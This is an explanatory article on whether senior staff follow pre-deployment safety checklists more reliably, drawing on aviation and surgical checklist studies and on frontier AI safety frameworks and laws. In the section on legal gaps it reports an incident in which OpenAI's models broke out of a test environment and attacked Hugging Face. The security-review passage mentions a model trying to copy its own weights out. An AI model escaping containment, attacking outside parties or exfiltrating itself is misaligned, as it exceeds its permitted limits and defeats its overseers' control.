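# Seniority and compliance with pre-deployment safety checklists in AI development

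## Pre-deployment safety checklists in AI, and the question of seniority

A pre-deployment safety checklist is a fixed list of checks that an AI company must complete and record before it releases a system to users or deploys it widely among its own staff. For the most capable systems, the checks include assessing whether the model could help someone make a weapon, whether its refusals hold up against a determined attacker, and whether an intruder could steal it. People carry out these checks or supervise the software that does, so they can forget a check or decide that it isn't needed this time.

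Senior staff usually give final approval, based on the assumption that experienced and high-ranking people follow required checks more reliably than their juniors do. This may be true, but nobody appears to have tested it directly inside an AI company. Most of the relevant evidence comes from cockpits, operating theatres and software teams.

### What a checklist is for

A checklist guards against omissions by people who already know the job. *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) describes three accidents involving American airliners within 25 months in the late 1980s. In each case, federal investigators listed misuse of a checklist among the probable causes. One of the three, Northwest Airlines Flight 255, took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats (the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed) and crashed shortly afterwards. Any airline pilot knows how to set flaps,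 but investigators found that this crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure they were set. The cockpit alarm for this mistake also did not sound, for reasons that remained unknown.

Human-factors researchers Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied checklist use by riding with 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours in all, and interviewing 15 pilots from seven airlines. They took no notes in the cockpit and did not tell the crews what they were watching for. They did not aim to produce statistical estimates. The paper's value lies in its account of how a checklist protects people through two kinds of redundancy. First, the crew configures the aircraft from memory and then uses the checklist to verify each item, so the second pass can catch a lapse in the first. Second, while one pilot reads and the other answers, each is supposed to watch the other.

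Degani and Wiener distinguish two kinds of checklist. With a do-list, the crew reads each item and does it before reading the next. With a challenge-response checklist, the crew does the work first and confirms it afterwards. The surgeon Atul Gawande calls these Read-Do and Do-Confirm in *The Checklist Manifesto*, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Read-Do suits tasks that people perform rarely or cannot hold in memory, but if someone is interrupted and resumes one line too low, there was no earlier pass to cover the skipped item. Do-Confirm includes that earlier pass, but it works only if the crew actually checks each item, for example by looking at the flap lever, instead of reciting the responses.

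Surgery has its own well-known checklist, which Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande* describes as 19 items that take two minutes. It includes steps that no surgeon needs to be taught. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the incision site, the operation and the patient's consent, and before the incision, everyone states their name and role.

People have disagreed for years about how long such a list should be. A step left off the list does not get a second check, but people are tempted to rush or skip a long one. Daniel Boorman, the Boeing checklist designer whom Gawande consulted, favored short lists that remind people of only the most critical steps.

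Checklists for AI releases tend to be do-confirm. Teams spend weeks running tests, then someone goes down a list and confirms that the tests were done and what they found. This happens at a release gate, which a system may not pass until named checks are complete and a named person or body has approved the release.

### What a frontier model passes before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The companies that build these models mostly set out their checks in a safety framework, a published policy that states which risks the company tests for, which results call for safeguards, and who decides on release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Several companies have since revised theirs, but the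 checks are still recognisable.

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives a novice with some technical background meaningful help towards making a known threat. Testers put expert questions to the model, set it laboratory-planning tasks, and sometimes run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must have safeguards in place first. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned.

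In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to trick, pressure or confuse the model into doing what it should refuse. They also look for failures that nobody thought to write a test for. Safeguard tests are narrower and measure how many harmful requests get past particular protections, such as the filters that screen requests and answers, and how much effort it takes to get one through. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include commitments to such protections at deployment.

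In outside testing, people who don't work for the company repeat some of the work. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. OpenAI's grade in that category was a C+, and five of the nine companies got a D- or an F.

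The security review covers theft of the model's weights, the files that hold everything it has learned. Anyone who copies them has the model without the filters or the company's monitoring. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover this. Reviewers have to consider insiders as well as outsiders, and they now count the model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out.

The company then writes a system card, a public document that describes the model, the tests and their results. A named person or committee gives the sign-off, the recorded approval that the checks have been met. Outsiders can't always tell who really controls the decision to release. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

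In practice, these steps overlap. Some tests run during training and others continue after launch, and a late change to the model can make an early result outdated. A company may also use a model internally well before releasing it to the public. The institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins.

Pre-deployment checklists in AI are very different from those for ordinary software. Before a routine update to a payments app, for example, a typical check is that the automated tests passed on the exact version about to ship. The tests give a yes-or-no result in minutes, and anyone who doubts it can run them again.

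*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), summarises a check from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model before release, with at least twenty business days recommended, and that access may include a minimally guardrailed version where one exists. Evaluators need this version because guardrails can fail, and a model trained to refuse will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge whether or not it has the knowledge.

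To tick this item honestly, somebody has to supply that version, somebody in security has to agree to let evaluators use it, and the release schedule has to leave four working weeks for testing. Working late at the end can't make up for two lost weeks. Interpreting the result also takes judgement. If the evaluators find nothing alarming, the model may be harmless in that respect, or they may not have pushed hard enough, which is why seven of the twelve frameworks contain some commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. The wording also leaves room for discretion, since twenty days is a recommendation and the extra access applies only as far as security allows. A company could give evaluators the ordinary guarded model for a week and still have something to record for this item.

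### Which of these duties are law

At first, all of these frameworks were voluntary. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. The accord on "super intelligence" that the heads of the largest American AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

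California changed the legal position with SB 53, a statute in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen put the penalty for breaking one's own framework at up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify their claims. The checks these companies are legally required to perform are therefore mostly those written into their own frameworks, and vague wording makes a framework hard to break.

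Companies can show that they meet the requirements of the EU's binding AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance in some other way. The Code goes further than SB 53 on testing. It calls for independent outside evaluation of new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later.

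New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The largest developers will have to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. The report is due by the time the model is deployed, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 already requires a similar report at that point, so both states have something close to a release-day checklist item. Fines under the RAISE Act run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE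 Act*.

These laws have gaps. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November, for creating a public nuisance and breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

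The duties fall on companies, which largely decide who runs a given test, who reads the result and who may say no. Seniority becomes relevant in these decisions.

### Experience, expertise and rank

Seniority can mean several things, including experience in the field, time at the company, and authority to stop a release, and a person can have one without the others. Colleagues would probably call a researcher with ten years in machine learning senior, and her job title might be senior too, even if she joined the company two months ago and has no authority to stop a release.

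Experience is the amount of a particular kind of work someone has done, measured in years, hours or cases. Someone who has trained models for ten years but joined the company two months ago may never have tested a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, and has hardly had time to see the company's release process from end to end. A junior colleague who has been through four releases has more experience with the checklist.

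Expertise is measured skill at a task. Ten years of experience may or may not have produced it, and the only way to know is to measure it. Our researcher could be excellent at finding faults in a training run but mediocre at eliciting hidden abilities from a finished model.

Rank is formal authority over other people or over a decision. The researcher has almost none, while a vice-president who has three years in the field and signs the release form has plenty. Which of the two is more senior depends on what you want to know. A study that finds "senior staff" more or less careful than others, without separating the three kinds of seniority, doesn't show which of them made the difference.

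The common assumption that senior people comply better draws on all of them at once, and it rests on three separate claims.

One is that senior people know more. They understand why a check exists, recognise when a result looks wrong, and may have seen what happens when someone skips the check. This is plausible for a check like the twenty-day evaluation, which depends heavily on judgement. It is less obviously relevant when someone simply omits a check. The crew of Flight 255 knew they had to set the flaps, and more knowledge would not have prevented the omission.

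Another possibility is that senior people care more, because they have a reputation to lose and a longer view of the field. There is some evidence that prominent people at least endorse the checks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% of them agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, red-team their models and commission outside audits. Company employees agreed with the survey's fifty proposed practices more strongly, on average, than respondents from universities or civil society. But the survey had no junior group for comparison. It also recorded what people thought laboratories should do, in the spring of 2023, when they had no release date in front of them, and it is easier to agree with a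 check than to delay a launch for it.

The remaining argument is about pressure: a senior person can tell an impatient executive that the model isn't ready, where a junior would keep quiet. This argument depends on rank. Long experience, like that of the ten-year researcher, may give someone the confidence to object, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a launch. Someone with that power may still not use it, since they may also have promised the launch to customers. California's legislators seem to have had employees without rank in mind in SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff who work on risk a way to report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to send whoever made the report monthly updates on what the company has done about it.

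## What counts as following a checklist, and how it is measured

A researcher has to define what counts as following a required check before testing whether senior people do so more reliably. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, list some of the definitions used in hospital studies: the responsible person has signed the form, the team has gone through every section, or someone has read every item aloud. They also cite a 2012 review in which compliance rates ranged from 12% to 100%. That range reflects both how careful the teams were and how the researchers defined compliance.

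### Completion, fidelity and attention

Completion is the share of checklist items that somebody has recorded as done. Fidelity is the share that people carried out as intended, with the required people taking part. Near the end of an operation, for example, a nurse counts the sponges to make sure none is still inside the patient. If she ticks the box without counting, the item adds to completion but not to fidelity. Forgetting to tick the box after she has counted lowers completion, but leaves the patient just as safe.

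Attention is harder to score. A nurse can read every item aloud to a full room without anything being checked, because the surgeon is adjusting a lamp and the anaesthetist is on the phone. Some observers therefore score active participation separately, by judging whether people were listening and answering.

None of these measures shows why someone left a check out. The psychologist James Reason distinguished unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. If the nurse means to count the sponges but forgets after someone asks her a question, that is a slip. (Reason called such memory failures lapses, but here "slip" covers any unintended omission.) If she skips the count because she decides the operation was too small to need one, that is a violation.

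Reason also sorted violations by their cause. A routine violation is a shortcut that people take out of habit, usually because nobody has ever objected. A situational violation happens when the rule seems impossible to follow in the circumstances, for instance when the team should hold a closing discussion but the surgeon has already left for the next patient. An optimising violation serves the person's own goals, such as finishing earlier or enjoying working fast. People can commit any of these without wishing anyone harm.

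The distinction matters for seniority because experience could reduce slips but increase violations. Someone who has done a thousand sponge counts may rarely forget one, but may feel freer to decide that a particular patient doesn't need it. If the two effects cancel out, a study that counts all omissions together would show no difference by experience.

### What hospitals record and what observers see

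Surgical teams complete the World Health Organization's checklist in three parts: the sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out before the first incision, and the sign-out before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The checklist is mandatory in Britain's National Health Service, where hospital audits showed teams using it in about 95% of cases.

Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, directly observed 294 operations in five hospitals and four surgical specialties. The observers recorded whether each team attempted a time-out and a sign-out. They judged the quality of each time-out by whether the team communicated all the information, everyone was present, and people took an active part.

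| What the team did | All five hospitals | Lowest hospital | Highest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the time-out | 87% | 42% | 100% |
| Communicated all the information | 55% | 15% | 83% |
| Had everyone present | 77% | 35% | 90% |
| Participated actively | 73% | 15% | 93% |

The overall figure is a share of all operations in the first row and a share of attempted time-outs in the other rows. Teams communicated all the information in 141 of the 294 operations (48%) and attempted the sign-out in 26 (9%).

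Depending on the measure, someone could report that British teams followed the checklist 95%, 87%, 48% or 9% of the time. Differences between hospitals also make it harder to compare ranks. If most of the senior surgeons in a study worked at the hospital where every team attempted the time-out, and most of the juniors worked at the one where 42% did, the seniors would look more careful even if rank had no effect. Surgical specialty made no detectable difference to how often teams attempted either part, which led the researchers to point to each hospital's culture.

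Observers found a similar gap in Colorado. More than 90% of the hospitals that answered a state survey said they had introduced the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then collected 854 observations from ten hospitals and scored each item. Teams verified the correct patient and procedure in at least 95% of cases, but they discussed the expected blood loss in only 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. Of the observers, 71% reported that physicians participated actively, while 9% reported that most of the team did not pay attention. Some omissions may have been harmless, since expected blood loss hardly matters in a simple hernia repair, but the study did not record how complex each operation was.

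Switzerland has both self-reported and observed figures, though from different hospitals. Fridrich and her co-authors gathered twelve hospitals' records of their own surgical checklist use in 8,622 operations between November 2020 and March 2021. The hospitals counted a section as applied if the team had completed at least one item in it. By that rule, teams applied the sign-out in 86% of operations. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers separated out the cases that hospitals had marked as partial. Nobody from outside checked the records, and the hospitals defined "partial" differently, with some using it for a form that lacked only a signature.

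Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, sent trained observers into the operating theatres of University Hospital Basel in 2017. The observers watched 32 sign-outs, of which teams carried out 7 (22%) correctly. The two studies covered different hospitals in different years and defined compliance differently, so the difference between 86% and 22% does not measure how much hospitals exaggerate their compliance.

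The Swiss time-out figures are much closer together. The twelve hospitals recorded a time-out in 94% of operations, and the Basel observers saw teams cover each of the medical and practical items in at least 96% of 72 time-outs, so direct observation doesn't always expose bad practice. The sign-out at Basel usually failed because the surgeon or a nurse had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. Many of these failures look like what Reason calls situational violations. They are easy to miss in a written record, since one person can fill in the form after the others have gone.

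### Nineteen items at 95% each

Suppose a surgical team does each of the checklist's 19 items 95% of the time, and that missing one item makes it no more or less likely to miss another. The chance that the team does all 19 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 19 times:

0.95^19 ≈ 0.38

A team that does each item 95% of the time does the whole list in only about 38% of operations. To do the whole list 95% of the time, it would need to do each item about 99.7% of the time.

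In practice, omissions tend to cluster. If the team ignores the whole list in 5% of operations and completes it in the rest, it scores 95% on each item and does all 19 items in 95% of operations. If it instead misses each item in 5% of operations, but never more than one item at a time, it misses something in 95% of operations and completes the list in only 5%. An item-by-item score of 95% is therefore compatible with completing the full list in anywhere from 5% to 95% of operations.

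*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tracked six safety steps at eight hospitals, including an airway assessment, antibiotics at the right time and a sponge count. Before the checklist was introduced, teams carried out the five steps that applied to most patients at rates between 54% and 94%. If the steps had been independent of each other, about 15% of patients would have received all five, but 34% received every step, which shows that completed steps clustered in the same patients. Much of this clustering came from differences between hospitals. At one hospital, 94% of patients got every step, and at two others none did.

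The choice of measure can also create or erase a difference between ranks. If juniors complete each item 95% of the time and seniors 97% of the time, seniors lead by two percentage points when scored item by item. If the measure is instead whether someone completed the entire list, and omissions are independent, seniors lead by 56% to 38%. Under the Swiss rule, which counts a section if at least one item in it was completed, both groups score almost 100%. Three researchers could report these results for the same people, call each one "compliance", and disagree about whether seniority matters.

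### Whether compliance changes what happens to patients

Haynes and colleagues collected data on 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist and 3,955 after, in cities including Seattle and New Delhi. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who got all six safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, which means teams still missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

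At individual hospitals, the all-or-nothing measure tracked the benefit only loosely. At one, 94% of patients got all six steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient got all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Teams at the second hospital had improved on individual steps, such as giving antibiotics at the right time, which rose from 30% of cases to 96%. Surgical-site infections there fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

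At the first hospital, the improvement may have come from things the researchers could not measure, such as team introductions and briefings. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other changes during those months could also explain some or all of the improvement.

Five years later, a much larger study found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications after hospitals introduced surgical checklists. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklists from July 2010, and hospitals across the province adopted them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The rate of death within 30 days or during the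 hospital stay went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Over the same period, the hospitals' self-reported compliance rose from 92% to at least 98%.

Supporters of the checklist doubted that figure. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the surgeon Lucian Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that people filling in a mandatory form will make sure every box is ticked. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

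Neither Gawande nor Leape was neutral. Gawande helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the 2009 study, and Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015). The British observations still make their suspicion of poor use reasonable, and Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence might explain their result. But anyone can blame a disappointing result on poor use if nobody measured how the checklist was used, and use was far from perfect in the 2009 study too.

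At a Dutch hospital described by Urbach and colleagues, teams completed the full checklist in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 when teams completed the full list, 1.16 when they completed part of it and 1.57 when they completed none of it. But Biffl and colleagues note that compliance at this hospital was worse in emergencies and with sicker patients, who were more likely to die whether or not the checklist was completed. The Ontario researchers thought that this kind of selection probably explained much of the apparent harm from skipping the list. It could also inflate the apparent benefit of completing it.

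Gawande also objected to the short follow-up and the study's limited statistical power. The second measuring period ran from three to six months after each hospital introduced the checklist, when some teams might still have been learning to use it. About a fifth of the procedures were eye operations, which almost nobody dies from, so the study had fewer informative cases than its size suggests.

Urbach and colleagues had already argued that the sample was large enough to detect an effect like the one in 2009. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half, but it is compatible with a reduction of 10% or 15%, which would still be well worth having.

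Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain, because their death rate was already below 1%. At the four hospitals in rich countries in the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, and that change was not statistically significant either.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a better design, called a stepped wedge, in a Norwegian trial reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Every group eventually gets the intervention, but in a random order, so the groups still waiting can serve as a comparison. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals worked as usual for at least three months and then adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart.

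Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. The second figure leaves out 820 operations in which the team did not use all three parts of the checklist. Including those operations raises the rate to 12.4%, still a large improvement. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance could explain that difference.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for comparing unlike groups of patients. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% after it, and complication rates vary between specialties. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and several other differences, and found that the odds of a complication were still roughly twice as high without the checklist. However, this analysis covered only the fully compliant operations, so it can't rule out that teams used the checklist most fully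 on patients who were likely to do well anyway.

Later work suggests how the checklist might help. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) studied one of the two Norwegian hospitals again. When teams used all three parts, they gave antibiotics before the incision in 63% of operations, up from 55%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

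Scotland introduced the surgical checklist more slowly than Ontario did and had a better result. In a study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the checklist was associated with a 37% relative reduction in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, which makes a general improvement in health care a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to it.

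A checklist that teams actually use probably prevents some complications, but its effect on deaths is less certain and may be much smaller than in the 2009 figures. Ontario's 98% compliance is weak evidence that teams there actually used theirs.

### The effect of being watched

Observation has its own weakness, because people tend to perform better when they know someone is watching. Urbach and colleagues suggest that this tendency, called the Hawthorne effect, might explain the strong results in earlier studies. Haynes and colleagues tested part of this idea. A data collector watched the operation for 37.5% of their patients, and complications still fell after the analysis adjusted for the data collector's presence. But staff at all eight hospitals knew about the new checklist, even when no data collector was there. The checklist also makes colleagues watch one another, so some of the Hawthorne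 effect may be part of how it works.

Researchers can try to keep observers inconspicuous. In Colorado, the observers were theatre staff who were not involved in the operation, and they took notes without the team's knowledge. At Basel, the observers came from outside the theatre staff, and teams openly acknowledged them in 21% of cases. The Basel teams introduced themselves in 99% of time-outs and covered expected blood loss in 99%, compared with 30% and 19% in Colorado. Being watched may explain some of that gap, but how much is unknown because the hospitals also used different checklists and rolled them out differently.

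A comparison between ranks is fair only if being observed affects each rank equally, and none of these studies tested that. Observation could plausibly change either rank's behavior more. A trainee is usually supervised already, so one more observer may change little, while a senior surgeon who normally works unsupervised may take more care than usual, and the study would then overstate the senior surgeon's usual compliance. Alternatively, the senior surgeon may not care what an observing nurse thinks, while the trainee, whose career depends on assessments, may follow every step.

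Suppose a trainee and a surgeon both do 80% of their checks when nobody is watching. If an observer's presence raises the trainee to 95% and the surgeon to 85%, the study will show a ten-point advantage for juniors that doesn't exist in unobserved work.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using records that staff make during their ordinary work, but rank can affect those too. In Ontario, an operating-room nurse often decided whether a team had completed the checklist. To record that a surgeon had skipped an item, the nurse had to be willing to leave the box blank.

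## Whether years of experience improve compliance

Most people would expect long experience of dangerous work to make someone more careful. They would expect a nurse with twenty years in operating theatres, who may have watched a surgeon reopen a patient to look for a missing sponge, to count sponges more carefully than a new nurse who knows about the risk from a lecture.

The expectation that experience improves compliance combines three claims: experience teaches people what can go wrong, people who know what can go wrong want to check for it, and people who want to check actually do. If any of these is false, experience could still improve compliance in another way, such as through practice, but the usual reason for trusting veterans would no longer hold.

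### Whether experience brings knowledge

Most of the large body of medical research on experience and knowledge suggests that more experienced physicians know less. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that compared physicians by age or years in practice. Twelve of the studies measured physicians' knowledge, and in all twelve the more experienced physicians did worse.

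In one of the better studies, Ayanian and colleagues surveyed 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family practitioners about heart-attack treatments after trials had settled whether they worked. Physicians under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in treatments that save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. Another good study, of 122 surgeons and anaesthetists, found that those with more years in practice knew less about the risks of blood transfusions and when to give them. Others among the twelve studies are weaker. Three reported no tests of statistical significance and relied on physicians who had chosen to retake a certification exam.

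*Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, a more recent study, found the same pattern. Physicians under 35 and those with less than ten years' service scored better than their older or more experienced colleagues.

In *The Pilot Proficiency Audit of Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities*, observers graded 62 airline first officers (co-pilots) on 74 items during normal flights. The pilots' knowledge was slightly below the expected level and neither improved nor declined with experience. Their skills improved with flight time and years of service, while what the audit classed as abilities declined markedly.

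Tests of medical knowledge mostly cover current recommendations, which recent graduates have just learned. They don't measure whether a physician remembers a patient who nearly died, and the argument for experience depends on that kind of memory. Choudhry and colleagues accept that older physicians may have better judgement in complex cases, but note that nobody had tested this rigorously.

Experience may therefore teach people what can go wrong without keeping them up to date on what the rules require. Similarly, at an AI company that keeps revising its safety framework, someone who learned the release process two versions ago might understand the dangers well and still miss a check added last month.

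### Whether knowledge leads to checking

People can also know a rule and not follow it. In one of the studies in the 2005 review, Zerr and colleagues gave physicians a guideline on treating infants with fever and tested them on invented cases. For each additional year since graduation, the odds of following the guideline fell by about 7%. If that rate holds over ten years, the odds fall by about half:

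0.93^10 ≈ 0.48

Outdated knowledge can't easily explain this result, because the physicians had the guideline. Some of the older physicians may have disagreed with it or trusted their own methods more. But only 36% of the physicians responded, and physicians don't always treat real patients the way they treat hypothetical ones.

Ford and colleagues studied cancer care in community hospitals. They found that physicians with more years in practice were less likely to follow guidelines on breast and rectal cancer, regardless of how involved they had been in creating the guidelines. For small-cell lung cancer, years in practice made no difference.

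Experience can also teach people that a danger is remote. Experienced pilots have seen more go wrong than beginners have, but they have also had far more uneventful flights. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes earlier research which found that mid-air collisions typically involved highly experienced pilots. High-hour pilots were less likely to scan properly for other aircraft, and their many successful flights seemed to have made them somewhat complacent.

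Wanting to keep people safe doesn't guarantee attention to a check either. *WHO Surgical Checklist Compliance and Attention Rates Among Different Specialties and Years*, by Ng, Yeatman and colleagues, reports an audit of 105 procedures in three hospitals in September 2022. Average compliance with the surgical checklist, excluding the sign-out, was 97%, but surgical staff were inattentive during the time-out in 38% of procedures. Most of the inattentive staff were doing other patient-care tasks, such as filling in drug charts. Some were talking to colleagues, and a few were scrubbing in.

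This audit is much less useful here because it doesn't compare consultants with trainees. The "years" in its title are years of auditing, from 2014 to 2022, and the published summary doesn't break down results by grade. The results do show why such a comparison should cover both completion and attention. Between the 2019 and 2022 audits, completion of the sign-in rose from 82% to 97%, but the share of procedures with inattentive staff also rose, from 33% to 38%. Consultants at a hospital could similarly complete more of the checklist than trainees while paying less attention to it.

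### How closely experienced physicians follow guidelines

The 2005 review also covered what physicians did and what happened to their patients. The 59 articles contained 62 evaluations, each of them a group of related results. This table sorts them by what the researchers measured and by how performance changed with age or years in practice:

| Measure | Worse on all outcomes | Worse on some | Rose, then fell | No association | Better on some or all | Total |
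|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Following standards for treatment | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| Patients' health and other outcomes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| All evaluations | 32 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 62 |

The studies in the two middle rows come closest to measuring compliance. More experienced physicians followed standards less well, on at least some outcomes, in 15 of the 24 studies of diagnosis and prevention and 14 of the 19 studies of treatment. That makes 29 of 43, or about two-thirds. (The paper's text gives 30 at one point, but its tables add up to 29.) Only two found that more experienced physicians did better.

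The differences were sometimes large. In a Florida survey, 72% of younger physicians said they fully followed the American Cancer Society's recommendations on mammography, compared with 49% of those over 50. In Quebec, Beaulieu and colleagues examined prescriptions for more than 11,000 patients with stable angina, a form of chest pain. Physicians with more than 20 years in practice had 42% lower odds of prescribing aspirin than those with less than ten. They found no difference for two other kinds of heart drug.

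Physicians may exaggerate in surveys how well they follow the rules. Choudhry and colleagues therefore compared studies that relied on self-reports with studies that used patients' charts or administrative records. Experienced physicians did worse in 71% of the self-report studies and 62% of the record-based studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern of experienced physicians doing worse also held among studies that adjusted for differences between patients.

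The review is still weak evidence about checklists. Many guidelines cover decisions that a physician makes alone, such as whether to screen a patient for cancer. The physician has to know the guideline, agree with it and remember it during the visit. A checklist shows the step when it is needed, and often somebody else reads it aloud. If experienced physicians do worse mainly because their knowledge is out of date, a checklist should remove much of the problem.

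Outdated knowledge can reduce the benefit of experience more on some checklist items than on others. Confirming that automated tests passed doesn't require recent training, but judging whether evaluators drew out a model's full abilities requires knowing the current methods.

Choudhry and colleagues also counted studies instead of pooling them, because the studies used too many different measures to combine. The count gives a study of 21 physicians the same weight as a survey of 3,436, and a small difference the same weight as a large one. It shows the direction of most results, but not how much worse experienced physicians do.

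The review may also have missed results that don't fit the pattern of worse performance with experience. Researchers who studied experience and found no effect may have struggled to publish. Others may have included age among a dozen characteristics and not mentioned it because it made no difference. The review acknowledges this but considers chance an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern. Among the 32 studies that focused on physician characteristics, 21 found worse performance with experience on at least some outcomes, and one found partly better performance.

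A more basic problem is that people with more experience also differ in other ways, such as when they trained. A 1990 survey comparing physicians with 30 years in practice to physicians with five would compare people who graduated around 1960 with people who graduated around 1985. If the first group followed modern guidelines less often, three decades of practice may have made them careless, or they may have learned medicine before anyone taught students to follow guidelines. The survey couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

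Researchers call the second possibility a cohort effect, meaning that the difference comes from people's generation rather than their stage of life. Choudhry and colleagues thought it might explain their results. Evidence-based medicine and formal quality checks had spread over the preceding decades, and older physicians might have been less familiar with them or less willing to accept them. If so, the gap should shrink as physicians who trained under the new system grow older.

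Other things also change with years in practice. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists declining memory, time away from formal training, shifting standards, accumulated cases and specialisation, and concludes that it is usually impossible to tell such factors apart. Of these, only accumulated cases are experience in the ordinary sense.

### What later reviews found

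*Physicians’ clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) reviewed studies published between June 2004 and November 2020. Of 63 evaluations, 27 (43%) found that more experienced physicians did better on at least some outcomes, 22 (35%) found no association, and 14 (22%) found that they did worse.

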